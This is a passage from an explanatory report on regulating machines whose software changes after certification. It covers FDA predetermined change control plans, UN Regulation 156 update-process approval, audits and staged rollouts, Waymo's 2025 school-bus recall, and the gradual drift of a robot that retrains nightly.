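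The maker's own planned updates also fall outside the definition, however much they alter the robot. If a notified body approved the type, the maker still needs that body's approval for changes that may affect conformity. If the maker assessed the robot without a notified body, no outsider has to examine the update or the plan behind it. The Regulation sets no standard for how specific a plan must be, though a court might well find that a vague line in the manual about "future improvements" does not make a particular change planned.

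### Approving a plan of changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the device and the plan together before the product goes on sale. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, expects this to be particularly useful for devices designed to change over time.

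The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA has also proposed extending such plans to devices without AI, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

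An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for later changes to the software.

A plan for a machine that moves a patient's body would need stricter tests. An invented example is a plan for a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps people with weak legs to walk. A network uses motion sensors to recognise when the wearer is about to take a step, and the motors then move the leg.

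| Part of the plan | Content for the exoskeleton |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the network up to four times a year so that it recognises steps sooner. The force limits of the motors and the intended patients stay the same. |
| Method | Collect recordings from 200 new wearers. Then have 60 others stand for 500 minutes each. Release the version only if it triggers no false step and recognises at least 98% of intended ones. Start with 20 clinics, and restore the old version if falls increase. |
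| Impact | Wearers need less effort to walk. A false step could make a standing wearer fall. Several updates together could have effects that none has alone. |

The standing test totals 30,000 minutes, enough to bound the rate of false steps at about one in 10,000 minutes if the minutes are independent. The maker must commit to this test before it knows how the new version will perform. This is an advantage over an ordinary update, where a disappointed developer may be tempted to look for an easier test.

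The plan's main weakness is that it covers only the effects somebody thought of. If the retrained network mistakes a coughing fit for the start of a step, and nobody coughs during the test, the test will miss the error and the new version will be released. The maker also runs the test itself, and although the FDA has approved the method in advance, it doesn't have to see each result before patients use the new version.

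Every version should have to meet a fixed limit or be compared with the version that the FDA approved, because small declines can add up. A laxer plan might let the share of steps recognised fall by 0.5 percentage points with each version, which sounds like ordinary measurement error. Over three years of quarterly updates, the share could then fall from 98% to 92% without a single failed test.

Some changes fall outside any plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. If the exoskeleton's maker wanted to offer it to children, for example, that change would be hard to treat as another round of retraining.

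### Approving the maker's update process

Road vehicles receive many more updates than anyone could plan in detail. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which the EU and many other countries apply, therefore requires approval of a carmaker's process for handling updates. The authority examines this process and the vehicle type separately, and the carmaker must pass both examinations, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. The process certificate lasts at most three years.

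The carmaker must have a procedure for checking whether an update affects an existing approval. It must consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", and whether any changed function affects the approval. For each update, the carmaker records the purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its tests.

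The Regulation also lets a carmaker give the software of an approved system an identification number that links it to the approval. According to UL Solutions, the number for steering software would begin with "RX79", named for the UN regulation on steering, followed by a version identifier. If the vehicle does not store such numbers, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority, and an inspector must be able to read them from the car through a standard connection.

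The weak point is that the maker decides whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. This decision is usually easy for a corrected map or a new radio menu. By the version argument, the old results probably don't cover a retrained network unless the maker has compared the two versions in detail. Depending on how strict the maker is, it would then go back to the authority anywhere from after every retraining to almost never.

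Even an approved process can become outdated. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a proposal to a UN working group that each process certificate should state which series of amendments to the Regulation it refers to, because newer amendments may require a different process.

Regulation 156 does not cover hospital robots. The nearest equivalent in the Machinery Regulation is full quality assurance, which requires the maker to report any intended change to its quality system. The wording does not require the maker to report a new network developed under the same system, so the notified body may first learn of the network at its next audit.

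### Surveillance, incident reports and withdrawal

If a maker releases software monthly and is audited once a year, there are twelve versions between audits, and if a fault appears at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average. The auditor can read the records of all twelve versions but will usually find only the latest on a robot. Surveillance audits are therefore better at revealing bad habits, such as releases without a signature, than at catching one bad version.

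An EU type-examination certificate lasts five years and can be renewed without new tests if the maker confirms that neither the approved type nor the state of the art has changed, and the notified body agrees. This is sensible for a car lift, but neither condition concerns the places where the machine works. A detector could therefore keep its certificate even if hospitals had replaced all their floors and uniforms since the original tests.

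Incident reports are valuable because they come from actual use, but they can be written only after something has gone wrong. Releasing an update in stages limits the damage. Suppose a maker installs it on ten robots and runs them day and night for two weeks, a total of 3,360 hours. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours has a 97% chance of showing up during the trial, compared with 3% for one that occurs once in 100,000 hours. After the update reaches all 500 robots, the rarer fault will occur about every eight days.

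Withdrawing the certificate comes later still. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker must then stop placing the product on the market, but the withdrawal does not in itself affect robots already in hospitals. The maker or a national authority has to act separately to get those robots repaired or removed. A hospital that keeps a copy of the certificate may not learn that it has been withdrawn.

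### Waymo's audits and the school-bus recall

Waymo has commissioned several reviews from the German testing company TÜV SÜD. One, announced in Waymo (2024), covered Waymo's work with police and fire crews. It included closed-course tests in which the cars had to recognise officers' instructions and deal with accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024).

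Waymo (2025) announced two more audits that November. In one, TÜV SÜD examined how the company manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether the staff followed them, then compared the results with the standard ISO 15026-2 and an industry guide. The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a car in a confusing situation contacts a person for more information. Its auditors spent several days on site and examined training and working practices. Waymo's account of the audits mentions no driving tests, so the audits provide no direct evidence of how the cars behave near a school bus.

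In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

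| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release |
| mid-September | most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | first known event: a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| October | engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | a safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | all 3,067 affected vehicles receive the fix |
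| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

In this case, the feature for making way had been harmless in earlier versions and became dangerous when another part of the software changed. An accurate certificate that the early August version stopped correctly for school buses could still have misled anyone who relied on it in late September. The effect of freezing the software would have depended on the date, since a freeze on 19 August would have prevented the fault and one on 1 November would have preserved it.

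Waymo finished the repair 56 days after the first known event. That is fast compared with a yearly audit, and it helped that Waymo owned every affected vehicle. Waymo knew of no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, cited a higher count of 19 incidents, which the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

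It is still unclear how well the fix worked. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers near school buses and refused to suspend service at school times. Austin's school district, however, reported five more incidents after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

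Most incidents came after the fix, but this could be true even if the fix lowered the incident rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. To use invented figures, if there were ten incidents a month for two months before the fix and 2.5 a month for the ten months after it, 20 would have come before and 25 after, although the rate had fallen by three quarters. The regulator has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates.

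Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

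The wrong answer from remote assistance shows that the same dangerous behaviour can still happen in another way after a software fix. An assessor checking a repair should therefore test whether the car stays behind the bus, as well as whether the faulty logic is fixed. TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme, and one wrong answer does not show that its auditors were mistaken about training and working practices.

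Waymo had to make further changes in June 2026, when it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### A robot that learns every night

Suppose a delivery robot retrains its network every night on that day's images. An assessor certifies that its detector misses at most one approaching person in 1,000, and the true rate on the day of the assessment is one in 2,000. Each morning the robot seems the same as the day before, but a year later it misses one person in 50. The certificate stopped being true when the miss rate first rose above one in 1,000, but the change from one day to the next was too small for anyone to notice when that happened.

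On a strict reading, the certificate applies only to the version that the assessor tested. It remains true of that version, but no robot runs that version any more. The certificate stopped describing the hospital's robot on the first night, so the hospital would need a new one every morning.

A more practical reader would choose the night on which the detector's miss rate crossed the limit of one in 1,000. If the rate rose by the same amount each time, that was the tenth night. Such a night exists because the limit is exact, unlike the word "heap" in the ancient puzzle where removing a single grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

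Nobody at the hospital could have known this. The difference between a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1.1 in 1,000 is about two nights' learning. To detect it by the usual standard for comparing two systems, an assessor would need about 1.6 million approaches with each version. If 20 people an hour approach the robot around the clock, collecting that many with one version would take more than nine years.

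A test each morning against the previous day's version would find almost no difference on any day of the year. The maker could instead keep the certified version on file, run it alongside the current version on each day's images, and reload it whenever the two disagree on more than one image in 1,000. The assessor could then certify every version within that limit, using the comparison of error rates above. But the certified version's error rate was measured in the old surroundings. If the nurses change to dark uniforms, both versions may fail to detect the same people and still agree on every image.
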